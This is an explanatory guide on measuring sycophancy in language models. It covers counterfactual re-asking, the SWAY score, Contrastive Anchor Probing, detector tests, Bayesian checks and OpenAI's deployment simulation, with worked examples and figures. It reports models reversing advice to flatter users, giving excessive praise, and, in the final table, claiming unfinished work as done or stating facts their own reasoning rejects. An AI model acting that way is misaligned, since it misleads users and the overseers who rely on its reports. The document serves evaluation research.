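
Researchers can test disputes between people in a similar way. In *ELEPHANT*, a later version of *Social Sycophancy*, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026) started with 1,591 forum posts in which the community had judged the poster not at fault. They had GPT-4o retell each story from the other person's side, then asked 11 models to judge both versions. On average, the models found both people not at fault in 48% of the disputes.

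| Model | Disputes in which it cleared both sides |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 15% |
| GPT-5 | 22% |
| GPT-4o | 40% |
| Llama 3 8B | 68% |

GPT-4o may have left out or softened damaging details when it retold the stories with a different narrator. If so, some of the verdicts that cleared both narrators were reasonable, because the two versions gave different facts.

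### How re-asking works

Counterfactual re-querying applies the same comparison to questions from an operator's own logs:

1. Choose a logged question in which the user states or hints at an opinion.
2. Write a version without the opinion and, if possible, another with the opposite opinion. Keep all the facts.
3. Send each version to the model several times, in separate conversations.
4. Label the position that each answer takes.
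5. Compare how often the model takes each position under the different versions.

Rewriting the question is the hardest step, because people mix opinions with facts. In the message "My doctor said I could probably stop the tablets, which would be wonderful," the operator can remove the preference at the end but has to keep the doctor's statement. That statement is evidence, and a model should give different advice to someone whose doctor has said nothing. In a long conversation, the operator may also have to edit earlier messages that reveal what the user wants.

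The version without an opinion shows how the model answers when the user hasn't expressed a view. An operator who compares only the two opposing versions can see that the answers differ, but not which opinion changed them. *SyPS* (2026) therefore scores each altered version of a prompt by how far it departs from a neutral version.

Labelling is easier here than in transcript mining because the judge model only has to identify whether an answer recommends quitting, not whether quitting would be wise. An operator can therefore use a judge no stronger than the model being tested. Instead of using a judge model, Buchan asked for a yes or no at the start of each answer and extracted it with a simple program, which agreed with human readers on 95 to 96% of a sample. But a model forced to give a short answer might have given more balanced advice in a normal conversation.

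### A worked example

In an invented case, a hospital pharmacist with three months' savings and no other job lined up asks whether to quit, and adds, "I really want to do this." The operator runs the logged question 30 times with that sentence and 30 times without it.

| Version of the question | Advises against quitting | Advises quitting | Share against |
|---|---|---|---|
| No opinion | 27 | 3 | 90% |
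| User favours quitting | 12 | 18 | 40% |

The user's preference lowers the share of answers against quitting by 50 percentage points. Because models choose their words partly at random, another 60 runs would give a slightly different result. The standard error measures the likely size of that variation:

√(0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 30 + 0.4 × 0.6 ÷ 30) ≈ 0.105, or 10.5 points

A rough 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, here from 29 to 71 points. The operator can be confident that the preference changes the advice, but not that the change is as large as 50 points. With the same percentages, 10 runs of each version would give an interval of about 14 to 86 points, and 100 runs would give 39 to 61.

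Running each version only once would be nearly useless. If the model advised against quitting 90% of the time regardless of the user's preference, the two answers would still differ in 18% of tests, and an operator who treated every difference as sycophancy would raise a false alarm each time.

In the 60 runs, the model encouraged 10% of users who stated no preference and 60% of those who said they wanted to quit. If stating that preference never makes the model less encouraging, about five in six of the encouraging answers to users who wanted to quit depended on their saying so. The operator still can't tell whether the pharmacist in the logged conversation would have been encouraged anyway. Some of the shift may also be justified, since a user's wish to leave is a fair consideration in career advice.

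The main disadvantage of re-asking is the amount of work it takes. Each conversation in this example needs 60 new answers and 60 labels, so checking 1,000 conversations would take 60,000 of each. A judge that only reads the transcripts would need to read 1,000. Re-asking therefore suits a small sample or conversations that another method has already picked out.

### A score for a whole set of questions

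Bhalla and Gligorić's measure, SWAY (short for "Shift-Weighted Agreement Yield"), compares the answers to many questions at once. It is for questions with two possible answers, one of which, A, serves as the reference:

S = log₁₀ [ (P(A | towards A) + τ) ÷ (P(A | away from A) + τ) ]

- P(A | towards A) is the share of questions to which the model answers A after a sentence suggesting that A is right.
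- P(A | away from A) is the share to which it answers A after a sentence suggesting that A is wrong.
- τ is a tiny constant, one millionth, that prevents division by zero.

If a model answers "yes" to 60% of the questions when the added sentence favours yes and 15% when it favours no, the ratio is 4 and the score S is about 0.60. A score of 0 means the suggestion made no overall difference, and a score of 1 means it made the reference answer ten times as common. A negative score means the model tended to move away from the suggestion.

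Bhalla and Gligorić tested six models on 500 questions from each of three sets. One set contained disputes from Reddit, another asked which of two answers to a question was better, and the third contained debate questions such as whether video games make children smarter. They added phrases like "It is certainly the case" in 12 wordings, and each model replied with a single token, such as "yes" or "no".

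The next table gives each model's average over the 12 wordings.

| Model | Forum disputes | Choosing the better answer | Debate questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 3 | 0.52 | 1.35 | 0.39 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.64 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.33 | 0.55 | 0.66 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.43 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.14 | 0.74 | −0.06 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.13 | 0.45 | 0.39 |

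The Claude models were the least affected on forum disputes, but the ranking changed between question sets. Haiku had the second-highest score when choosing between answers and the lowest on debate questions. An operator that tested only one kind of question could misjudge which model is most easily swayed by the user's opinion.

The logarithm can also exaggerate small differences. Mistral's highest score was 5.97, for choosing the better answer after "Consider that it's certainly A". A score that high is possible only if the model never chose A when told it was certainly not A, and chose A about 93% of the time when told it certainly was. If it had chosen A once in 500 questions when steered away from it, the score would have been about 2.7. Without the 5.97, Mistral's average in the middle column would fall from 1.35 to 0.93.

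The score also depends on which answer is used as the reference. In the 60% and 15% example, the model answered "no" to 85% of the questions when the sentence favoured no and 40% when it favoured yes. Using "no" as the reference lowers the score from 0.60 to 0.33. The difference is 45 percentage points with either reference, so it is worth reporting alongside the score.

SWAY is a score for a set of questions and is not useful for a single conversation. With one question and one answer to each version, each share is either 0 or 1, so the score can only be 0, 6 or −6. To study one conversation, an operator needs repeated runs, as in the pharmacist's case.

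A low score isn't always good either, because a model that ignored its users completely would score 0. Bhalla and Gligorić checked for this when they tested a remedy. They had models consider what they would answer if the user had suggested the opposite, which brought most scores on the debate questions close to 0. The models still gave a mix of yes and no answers, and Claude Sonnet still changed its answers when the researchers supplied evidence.

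### How the strength of the user's wording matters

Bhalla and Gligorić varied how sure the added sentence sounded, from "it might be the case" to "it is certainly the case". Averaging their scores across the six models and four types of sentence gives these results:

| Wording | Forum disputes | Choosing the better answer | Debate questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tentative ("might", "maybe") | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.26 |
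| Fairly confident ("probably") | 0.32 | 0.58 | 0.53 |
| Certain ("certainly") | 0.32 | 1.06 | 0.43 |

Moving from tentative to fairly confident wording raised the average in all three sets. Wording that expressed certainty nearly doubled the average for choosing between answers, partly because of Mistral's extreme score, but lowered it on debate questions. The drop was largely because the Claude models often moved away from the suggestion when it was phrased as a question. Haiku said yes only about a ninth as often after "Isn't it certainly the case?" as after "Isn't it certainly not the case?" That might be resistance to pressure, but the model may have misread the second question, which is awkwardly worded.

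Instructions had the strongest effect. After the instruction "Consider that it is certainly the case", every model had a positive score on every question set. In Bhalla and Gligorić's detailed results, the effect of such instructions rose at both steps up in certainty in only 12 of the 18 combinations of model and question set, although they describe it as rising steadily with certainty for all models.

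Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026), in *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*, studied wording with factual questions, which let them also check whether the model was right. They gave 14 open models 42,608 questions with no opinion, with a correct opinion and with an incorrect one, in 21 phrasings. Every model was most accurate after a correct opinion and least accurate after an incorrect one. Larger models gave up correct answers less often.

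The phrasing "I am not very sure that the answer is X" influenced the model least. Claiming to be an expert or telling the model not to let the user down made little difference compared with other ways of presenting the same opinion. This contradicts earlier research, and Seo and colleagues attribute the discrepancy partly to their own questions having a single checkable answer.

Presenting the wrong answer as a shared opinion reduced average accuracy the most, from about 57% to 28%. But that prompt read, "We think the answer is X. What do we think the answer is?", so a model that replies "X" has answered the question correctly as written. Attributing the wrong answer to an unnamed expert caused the next largest drop, 16 points, which is probably a better guide to how much the phrasing of an opinion can matter.

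Operators should reverse the user's opinion without changing its strength. If the logged user wrote "I'm certain I should quit", the opposite version should say "I'm certain I should stay". If it said "maybe I should stay", a different answer could come from either the changed opinion or the user's lower confidence.

### Contrastive Anchor Probing

A method called Contrastive Anchor Probing, published in August 2026, uses re-asking to collect examples of stance reversal on a large scale. Its developers wrote 600 topics in 12 areas of everyday advice and put each model through the same steps:

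1. Ask for advice on a topic 30 times without stating a preference.
2. Keep the topic only if at least 80% of the answers take the same side. That side is the model's "anchor".
3. Ask again as a user who prefers the opposite side.
4. Label each new answer as a reversal if it abandons the anchor for the side the user prefers.

The pharmacist's question would pass the filter, because 27 of the 30 neutral answers advised against quitting. The 18 answers that encouraged quitting when the user wanted to would count as reversals, a rate of 60%.

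The method produced 290,460 labelled responses across 17 models. Reversal rates ranged from about 5% to 56% and tended to be lower for more capable models. This range suggests that an operator's choice of model can greatly affect how often users hear their own preference repeated as advice.

The filter ensures that the model had a position to abandon. Without it, a model that answered at random would seem to reverse about half the time. But an 80% threshold leaves some noise. The pharmacist's model encouraged quitting in 10% of neutral runs, so about 10 points of its 60% reversal rate would have occurred without any stated preference. A reported rate of 5% could therefore include many answers unrelated to the user's opinion. Operators can correct for this by subtracting the neutral rate, as in the 50-point calculation.

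The filter also removes topics on which a model gives mixed advice, so the published rates don't cover them. A user's preference may have the most influence on these topics, because the model has no firm position.

### Trying to detect a reversal from the answer alone

The developers then used their labelled responses to test whether a detector could tell sycophantic advice from ordinary advice by its style. Such a detector would need to read only one answer, so the operator wouldn't have to ask the question again.

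They tried classifiers trained on the labelled answers and zero-shot judges, which are language models given instructions but not trained on examples. The best classifiers averaged about 70% AUROC, while the zero-shot judges averaged close to 50%, the score for guessing.

As in Advani's test of judges, AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen failure, here a reversal, a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen sound answer. The curve plots the share of reversals caught against the share of sound answers wrongly flagged at every possible flagging threshold.

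For example, suppose a detector gives two reversals scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and two sound answers scores of 0.6 and 0.2. The reversal has the higher score in three of the four possible pairs of a reversal and a sound answer, so the AUROC is 75%.

AUROC doesn't depend on how common reversals are, which makes it useful for comparing detectors. But it can make a detector sound more useful than it would be in practice. Suppose a detector with an AUROC of 70% is run on 1,000 answers, 100 of which are reversals. If the scores for reversals and for sound answers follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that catches 50 of the reversals will also flag about 206 of the 900 sound answers, so only about one flag in five will be correct.

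### Why the judges did so badly

Judge models may still be able to detect sycophancy despite the near-chance results, because this test used small models and showed them only the assistant's answer. Stronger models might have done better. A judge that reads "you should leave the job" without the user's message can't know whether the user wanted to leave, wanted to stay or had no preference.

The developers also told the models not to mention the user's preference in their answers, so detectors could not rely on phrases such as "since you're so keen to go". This made the experiment a cleaner test of whether reversals have a recognisable style. However, real answers often contain such phrases, and an operator's judge can normally read the whole conversation.

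Judges have done better on other tests. In *Gotta Catch them all* (2026), GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 sorted 5,000 answers into five groups: three forms of sycophancy, ordinary answers and deliberately anti-sycophantic ones. Each judge got about 58% right, compared with 20% by chance. They recognised about 92% of the anti-sycophantic answers but, if the groups were of equal size, only about half of the rest.

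The judge in *PersistBench* (2026), a study of how models use long-term memories about their users, achieved 83% precision and 81% recall on 50 answers that people had labelled for sycophancy. In *BrokenMath* (2025), which tests whether models will "prove" false theorems, GPT-5-mini classified up to 95% of 250 solutions correctly.

The tasks explain much of the difference. A false theorem is false whatever the user wanted, so a judge can find the failure in the answer itself. *PersistBench*-style labels record whether an answer looks sycophantic to a person, and a judge can learn to make the same judgment. Contrastive Anchor Probing's labels are harder to match because they depend on what the model said in 30 other conversations. A person reading a single answer might not do much better than the judges.

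Showing the judge the user's message would help it recognise agreement, but agreement alone doesn't show that the model would reverse its answer if the user's opinion changed. A strong judge could make a good guess by working out what advice would be sensible, but this particular model might not give that advice. Re-asking measures how the model actually answers.

### Detectors and unfamiliar models

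A detector also has to keep working when the operator switches to a different model. In one test, Contrastive Anchor Probing trained RoBERTa-base, a small language model from 2019, on answers from one family of models and tested it on every family. It averaged 66.7% AUROC on the family it was trained on and 59.5% on the others.

| Trained on | Tested on | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma | GPT | 54.4% |
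| Mistral | GPT | 56.1% |
| GPT | Qwen | 64.7% |
| Gemini | Qwen | 65.0% |

Detectors trained on open models did little better than guessing on GPT, while those trained on GPT or Gemini worked somewhat better on Qwen. Reversals were easier to detect in models that reversed more often, perhaps because their flattery is more formulaic. All the detectors performed close to chance on GPT-5.6 Luna. The method may therefore be weakest on more capable models, since these tend to reverse less often.

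Training on several families gave much higher scores. When the developers trained on two open families and tested on a third, simple pooling reached 85.0%, and their own method, which steers the detector toward features common to all the models, reached 87.3%. When they trained on nine open models and tested on five GPT models, pooling reached 78.2% and their method 79.5%.

These results seem odd compared with the earlier ones. A pooled detector scored 85% on a family it had never seen, while a detector trained on a single family scored 66.7% on that same family. Pooling adds examples and variety, which should help, but the difference in topics may matter more.

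In the single-family test, the developers made sure that no topic appeared in both the training and test data. For the pooled tests, they say only which models they held out, so the topics may have overlapped. If they did, a detector could learn the usual advice on each topic. For example, if most models advise the pharmacist to stay, it could learn that "quit" is nearly always a reversal on that topic, then apply the rule to a new model without recognising anything about sycophantic writing. The developers' own method groups training answers that share a topic and a label, which would make such rules easier to learn.

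Holding out topics and model families at the same time would show how much of the improvement comes from this. Until someone does so, the pooled scores are a poor guide to how a detector would perform on unseen questions.

An operator whose users often ask the same things could still run a neutral version of each common question 30 times, store the results, and flag logged answers that depart from the usual advice in the direction the user wanted. The same stored results could be used to check many conversations. The flagged answers would still need checking, because two people who ask whether to quit their jobs may have very different savings.

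## What can make re-asking give a wrong verdict

Re-asking shows whether an answer changes with the user's opinion, but a change isn't always a failure. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) sets three conditions for sycophancy: the user gives a cue, the answer moves towards it, and the answer becomes materially worse as a result. Re-asking tests only the first two, so it can flag reasonable changes as failures. It can also miss sycophancy because the edited question still contains the cue or because the operator's labels don't capture what changed.

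### When the user's opinion is evidence

Suppose a user is selling a car and asks how likely the buyer is to go through with the deal. If the user adds "I believe he'll buy it", a higher estimate may be sensible, because the user has met the buyer. *BASIL* separates reasonable changes from excessive ones using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability given new evidence.

The method starts with the model's own estimates. In this invented example, the model puts the chance of a sale at 40%. The buyer then asks when he can collect the car. The model estimates that 60% of buyers who go through with a deal would ask this, and 20% of those who back out. Bayes' rule gives the chance of a sale after the question:

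(0.6 × 0.4) ÷ (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6) = 0.24 ÷ 0.36 ≈ 67%

The method then asks the model directly for that chance, in three ways:

| Opinion in the prompt | Model's answer |
|---|---|
| None | 65% |
| "Sam believes he'll buy it" | 72% |
| "I believe he'll buy it" | 85% |

The rise from 65% to 72% reflects the weight the model gives to another person's opinion. *BASIL* treats the further rise to 85% as sycophancy, because the only difference is who holds the opinion. The final 85% is also 18 points above the 67% implied by the model's own estimates.

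The researchers tested models on how conversations would end, whether actions were moral and whether behaviour was acceptable in a given country. They measured changes in log odds, which is the natural logarithm of p ÷ (1 − p) for a probability p. In the car example, Sam's opinion adds 0.33 to the log odds, and presenting that opinion as the user's adds another 0.79.

| Model | Effect of someone else's opinion | Extra effect when it is the user's |
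|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.04 | 1.16 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.08 | 0.62 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.26 | 0.35 |
| Phi-4 14B | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.08 | 0.07 |

The extra effect of the opinion being the user's own was statistically significant for every model. But for GPT-4o mini, about four-fifths of the total change also occurred when the opinion was someone else's. An operator who compared only the versions with and without the user's opinion would count the whole change as sycophancy.

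Operators can add a third-party version to their own tests, but it is an imperfect control because mentioning one person's support may hint at what the user thinks. The car seller also knows more about the buyer than Sam does, so some of the extra rise may be justified.

Sycophancy sometimes made the estimates more consistent with Bayes' rule. When GPT-4o mini had already overreacted to the evidence, adding the user's opinion increased its average error by 0.097 on a scale from 0 to 1. When it had underreacted, the opinion reduced the error by 0.104. The overall change was close to zero, so an operator who looked only at average error would have missed the sycophancy. Checking against Bayes' rule also shows only whether a model's estimates are consistent with each other, so if the initial 40% was badly wrong, the 67% will be too.

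### When a preference should change the advice

A preference needs different treatment because it concerns what the user values. The pharmacist's wish to leave can fairly affect the advice, but it doesn't change how long three months' savings will last or how quickly pharmacists find new jobs.

The operator can ask for those estimates separately, with and without the preference. If the advice changes but the estimates don't, the model may just be taking the user's wishes into account. If the model also becomes more optimistic about the job market, sycophancy is more likely.

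An operator that counts every changed answer as a failure may also make its model worse. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou and colleagues, 2026) tested four small open models on factual and mathematical questions. When a model answered correctly, a simulated user suggested a wrong answer and asked "Are you sure?" When it answered wrongly, the user gave it a note with evidence for the right answer.

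Llama 3.1 8B abandoned about 70% of its correct answers under pressure and corrected 61% of its wrong ones after reading the note. It corrected only 54% when the user presented the same note as a personal view, and the other three models showed a similar drop. After Llama was trained to resist pressure, the share of correct answers it abandoned on one set of fact-checking questions fell by 33 percentage points, but its rate of evidence-based corrections fell by about 50 points. A model can therefore do better on a re-asking test by changing its answers less often, even when they are wrong.

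### When the model was unsure to begin with

A model may also adopt the user's view because it had no firm answer of its own. Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, studied this with seven models and multiple-choice questions on medicine, economics and business:

1. They asked each question 100 times, or 50 for GPT-5.4, and recorded how the answers were spread over ten options.
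2. They asked it again with only four options, one of them correct.
3. They put forward a fifth option, always a wrong one, and asked the model to keep its answer or switch.

They measured the spread as entropy, H = −Σ p log₂ p, where p is each option's share of the answers. Entropy is 0 if the model always gives the same answer and 1 if its answers are split equally between two options. The pharmacist's neutral answers, split 90% to 10%, have an entropy of about 0.47.

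The table gives the average share of questions on which the models switched. "Certain" means an entropy of 0.

| Subject | Certain | Uncertain | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical diagnosis | 29.0% | 39.6% | 31.3% |
| Medical treatment | 24.5% | 35.1% | 26.6% |
| Economics | 10.1% | 37.6% | 12.6% |
| Business | 16.2% | 29.9% | 19.2% |

Models switched more often when they were uncertain. The largest gap was for Llama 3.3 70B on economics, where the switching rate rose from 7% when the model was certain to 77% when it was uncertain. But the rates for all questions were only 2 to 3 points higher than the rates for questions where the model was certain. So uncertainty can matter a lot for a particular question without changing a model's overall score much.

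Guo and colleagues call switching under certainty "pure sycophancy", which may be too strong. Their standard prompt asked the model to consider another option without saying that anyone favoured it, so some models may have switched just because they were asked to reconsider. In a separate test, models were generally more likely to switch when the prompt attributed the option to an expert.

Operators already run the neutral question many times, so they can check for uncertainty and report results separately for questions with consistent and mixed neutral answers. Uncertainty doesn't fully excuse the model's answer, though. If the model is uncertain whether the pharmacist should quit, its answer should make that clear instead of confidently repeating what the pharmacist wants to hear.

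### Flattery that every user receives

Some models may encourage any plan a user describes. If the operator removes "I really want to do this" from the pharmacist's message, such a model will still recommend quitting, and the test will show no effect. The operator can catch this by also asking about the opposite plan, as in the test with cats and dogs.

Testing both sides, which Buchan calls "dual-stance evaluation", is also useful for checking a remedy. He altered the internal activations of Llama 3 8B to push it towards disagreement. On matters of taste, such as cats and dogs, its agreement fell by 92% for one side and 75% for the other. But its agreement with correct facts, such as that the Earth is round, also fell by 20%. A test that used only false statements would have missed this side effect, because the model almost never agreed with them even before the change.

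Agreement with both sides doesn't prove sycophancy. On the ethics of zoos, the model agreed with opposing views 73% and 87% of the time, but the alteration reduced its agreement by only 24%, compared with the 72% Buchan predicted from other topics. He suggests that the model may have learned a value in training that only looks like sycophancy. The result comes from one topic and one small model, so this explanation is only a guess.

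Praise is harder to test because it often has no opposing side. Someone who shares a poem may express no opinion about it, and the model may call every poem wonderful. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Praise*, compare the praise in a reply with the amount that the user's work deserves:

Excess praise = max(0, praise given − praise warranted)

How much praise is warranted depends on the quality of the work and the user's expected ability. A five-year-old who gets a sum right deserves more enthusiasm than an engineer who does the same. By this measure, 12.0% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's replies contained excessive praise, compared with 15.1% for GPT-5.4 and 32.3% for DeepSeek V4 Flash. Sonnet's rate varied greatly by subject, with 41.9% for moral reasoning and 0.3% for chemistry.

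People can reasonably differ, to some extent, about how much praise is too much. Two experienced schoolteachers labelled some of the replies, and their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.58 with each other and averaged 0.45 with the researchers.

Operators could adapt re-asking to test praise by changing the quality of the work instead of the user's opinion. For example, they could add clumsy lines to a poem and check whether the model praises it less.

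### Opinions in memory and earlier messages

Many chatbots store information about their users between conversations. If the pharmacist complained about the job last month, the model may still have a note of it after the operator edits today's message. Both versions of the message will then produce similar answers, and the operator may wrongly conclude that the pharmacist's preference had no influence. *PersistBench* tests this situation by pairing neutral questions with stored memories that contain strong views.

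In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) collected two weeks of chatbot conversations from 38 US students, who sent an average of 90 messages each. They then compared the personal advice five models gave with and without information from these conversations. Adding a memory profile, a summary of what the model knew about the user, increased excessive agreement by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT-4.1 Mini. GPT-5.1 showed no significant change.

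Bhattacharjee and colleagues found a similar effect with invented users. Placing a user's profile directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement in all 14 models they tested, by an average of 7 percentage points. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A different person's profile had little effect, which suggests the models were responding to the user's details and not just to a longer prompt.

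An operator therefore needs to remove the user's opinion from both the message and the memory, while keeping any relevant facts. The operator should start with the memory the model actually had, because a test that used the old transcripts instead could underestimate sycophancy. According to *Recalling Too Well* (2026), memory systems make models more sycophantic than the full chat history does, and much of the increase comes from the step that extracts the memories.

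Long conversations cause a similar problem. A model may soften its advice a little in each reply without clearly reversing it. If the operator edits only the last message, the model's earlier replies remain in the context, and they already lean towards the user's view. To remove the opinion from the start, the operator has to regenerate those replies, and the user's later messages may no longer make sense as responses to the new ones.

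### Warnings that disappear

A model can also give the same recommendation but leave out something the user wouldn't want to hear. Suppose it always advises the pharmacist to find another job before quitting. In 27 of 30 neutral runs, it also warns that three months' savings may not cover a long search. When the pharmacist sounds keen to leave, the warning appears in only 9 of 30. An operator that labels only the recommendation will find no change, even though the warning rate fell by 60 percentage points.

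To catch such omissions, the operator can list the main points in the neutral answers and count how often each one appears in the answers to the other version. This takes more work than labelling a recommendation. The judge model also needs to recognise the same warning in different words.

### Writing a neutral version of a long message

Opinions are even harder to separate from facts when one sentence expresses both, as in this invented message: "I've been at the firm nine years and they've passed me over again. My wife is due in March and thinks I'd be mad to leave. I can't face another winter there. Should I go?"

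The third sentence reveals which answer the user would prefer, but it may also be a sign of burnout, so an operator who deletes it removes information that a good adviser would consider. Replacing it with "I find the job exhausting" is a reasonable compromise, though it still hints at a wish to leave.

The user's tone can also affect the answer. In Bhattacharjee and colleagues' tests, models agreed inappropriately with 34% of messages from users who seemed closed to disagreement, compared with 14% from those who seemed open to it. If a rewrite removes the user's opinion and also makes the user sound calmer, either change could explain a different answer.

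An operator can check a rewrite in several ways:

- Ask someone who didn't write it to list the facts in both versions and look for differences.
- Show only the neutral version to a few readers and ask which answer the user is hoping for. If most guess correctly, the message still contains a cue.
- Reword the original but keep the opinion. If the model's answers change anyway, some of the effect comes from the wording.
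- Have different people write neutral versions and see whether the results agree.

Small changes in wording can alter the size of an effect. In a small follow-up test of Llama 3.2 3B, *BASIL* found an extra user effect of 0.59 with "I think" and 0.86 with "I'm pretty sure". The effect was clear in both cases, but a precise figure based on one rewrite may be unreliable.

### The chat interface and the API

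Researchers usually test models through an API (application programming interface), which lets software send prompts directly to a model. Most people use a chat website or app, where the company may add its own instructions, safety measures and memory. Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, compared the two for four models, using the measures from *ELEPHANT*:

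- Validation: affirming the user's feelings or behaviour
- Indirectness: softening criticism or advice
- Framing: accepting the user's description of the situation without challenge
- Moral sycophancy: telling both sides of the same dispute that they are not at fault

The first three measures used 1,000 forum posts, and the fourth used 1,000 pairs of opposing accounts. The table gives the rate through the API on default settings, then the rate in the chat interface.

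| Model | Validation | Indirectness | Framing | Moral sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 96% → 96% | 75% → 92% | 63% → 93% | 20% → 45% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 82% → 93% | 33% → 64% | 45% → 60% | 22% → 38% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74% → 89% | 39% → 61% | 63% → 59% | 11% → 21% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 89% → 90% | 40% → 46% | 62% → 63% | 82% → 43% |

The chat interface was usually more sycophantic, but DeepSeek's moral sycophancy fell by almost half. The study can't show which interface features caused the differences.

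The moral sycophancy figures are the most reliable because the models had to give a fixed verdict, so no judge model was needed. On the other measures, the GPT-4o judge labeled more replies sycophantic than people did. Among replies where two human reviewers agreed about framing sycophancy, they labeled 30% sycophantic and the judge labeled 52%. If the judge overcounted equally in both settings, the comparison between them would still be sound, but the rates would be too high.

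An operator's worst mistake would be to compare a logged answer from the chat interface with a neutral answer from the API, because any difference could come from the user's opinion, the interface or both. Running both versions through the API avoids that confusion but may still give the wrong rate for the product people use. An operator should send both versions through a copy of its live system, with the same instructions and memory settings. Outside researchers can't normally do this, so Klem and Peters released a tool that automates tests through the chat websites.

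### What experts count as sycophancy

Even a well-run test depends on which behaviours the operator regards as sycophantic. In *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) asked 106 researchers to rate 24 behaviours from −3 (highly non-sycophantic) to +3 (highly sycophantic). About 94% agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem in current AI systems, but they often disagreed about what counts as sycophancy.

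A single expert's ratings had a reliability of 0.18, where 1 means perfect agreement. The average across all 106 experts had a reliability of 0.96 because individual differences largely cancelled out. The survey therefore gives a good picture of the group's overall view, but two operators that each consulted a different expert could get very different answers.

The experts gave the highest rating to abandoning a correct answer when the user objects. They rated subtler ways of favouring a user's position, such as presenting evidence selectively, about the same as open agreement (averages of 1.20 and 1.13). For behaviour directed at the user personally, open forms such as unwarranted praise averaged 1.15, but subtle forms such as a deferential tone averaged only 0.14.

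Re-asking works best for detecting changes of position, which most experts would count as failures. It is a poor test for unearned praise, which they also count as a failure, and its results on tone would be open to dispute even if the measurements were accurate.

The choice of definition for sycophancy can reverse a ranking of models. Ye and colleagues point out that Gemini was the most sycophantic model on SycEval, a benchmark of factual pushback, and the least sycophantic on *ELEPHANT*. An operator that reports a "sycophancy rate" should therefore name the behaviour it measured, such as "changed its career advice to match the user's preference".

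## Replaying logged conversations through another model

In a replay, the operator gives the opening of a logged conversation to a new model, which writes the next response. The user's words stay the same, unlike in re-asking, which changes them and keeps the same model. Replay lets the operator see before a launch how the new model would answer people who already use the service. Potts and Sudhof's rerun of WildChat prompts and Anthropic's stress test were replays, but neither used a random sample of current traffic, so they couldn't forecast how often a new model would fail in ordinary use.

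OpenAI has tried to make such forecasts for ChatGPT. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes the method and compares its forecasts with what happened after release.

### How deployment simulation works

The method has five steps:

1. Sample the openings. OpenAI picks user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model, giving each eligible message the same chance. It keeps the conversation up to that message and deletes the rest.
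2. Regenerate the response. The new model answers the message in conditions as close as possible to the live service.
3. Search for new failures. An automated audit looks through the responses for kinds of misbehaviour that aren't yet on OpenAI's list.
4. Freeze the graders and make the forecast. OpenAI adds any new kinds to the list and fixes the instructions for the judge model that looks for each one. The share of replayed responses that the judge flags is the forecast.
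5. Check after release. OpenAI runs the same judges on real conversations with the new model and compares the rates.

If OpenAI sampled the garlic seller's first message, the new model would answer it without seeing the original reply. If it sampled "perfect, thank you!", the new model would read the earlier advice as its own and would have to correct it unprompted, to a user who is happy with it.

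Williams and colleagues tested the method on the reasoning models of the GPT-5 series, using about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven were mostly types of content that OpenAI prohibits, such as harassment, and nine were mostly forms of deception, such as inventing search results. The conversations came from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and the sample left out temporary chats, business accounts and conversations with attached files. Rates of misbehaviour may be different in the excluded conversations.

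### How accurate the forecasts were

Williams and colleagues first checked whether replay could predict if a misbehaviour would become more or less common. They compared it with OpenAI's "challenging prompts", a test set of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. Where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replay predicted the right direction in 92% of cases and the challenging prompts in 54%.

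Those percentages come from 13 cases, all about disallowed content, of which replay got 12 right and the test set 7. Three of the test set's six misses concerned extremist content, where no model had produced a violation on the test set, so it predicted no change. Without those three cases, replay would have been right in 9 out of 10 and the test set in 7. When Williams and colleagues included the other kinds of misbehaviour, replay was right in 84% of the cases with a change that large.

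The forecast rates were also fairly close to the real ones. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives a median error of a factor of 1.5. If the real rate were 10 cases per 100,000 responses, a forecast with that error would be either 15 or about 7. Across 60 forecasts, the correlation with the real rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, where a rise from 1 to 2 counts as much as a rise from 100 to 200.

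The correlation is not very impressive, because some kinds of misbehaviour are always much more common than others. For the 20 GPT-5.4 forecasts alone, the correlation calculated from the published rates is about 0.88. Assuming that GPT-5.4 would show each kind of misbehaviour as often as GPT-5.2 gives a correlation of about 0.87.

Williams and colleagues ran a formal version of this comparison and found no overall gain from replay (p = 0.66). Replay was closer in 11 of the 20 categories. These included 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but only 3 of the 9 where it was steadier. Operators don't know in advance which rates will change, so they can't limit replay to the categories where it does well.

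The table gives some of the rates per 100,000 responses.

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stating facts that its own reasoning treats as untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Claiming to have finished work it hasn't | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
| Concealing uncertainty | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 |
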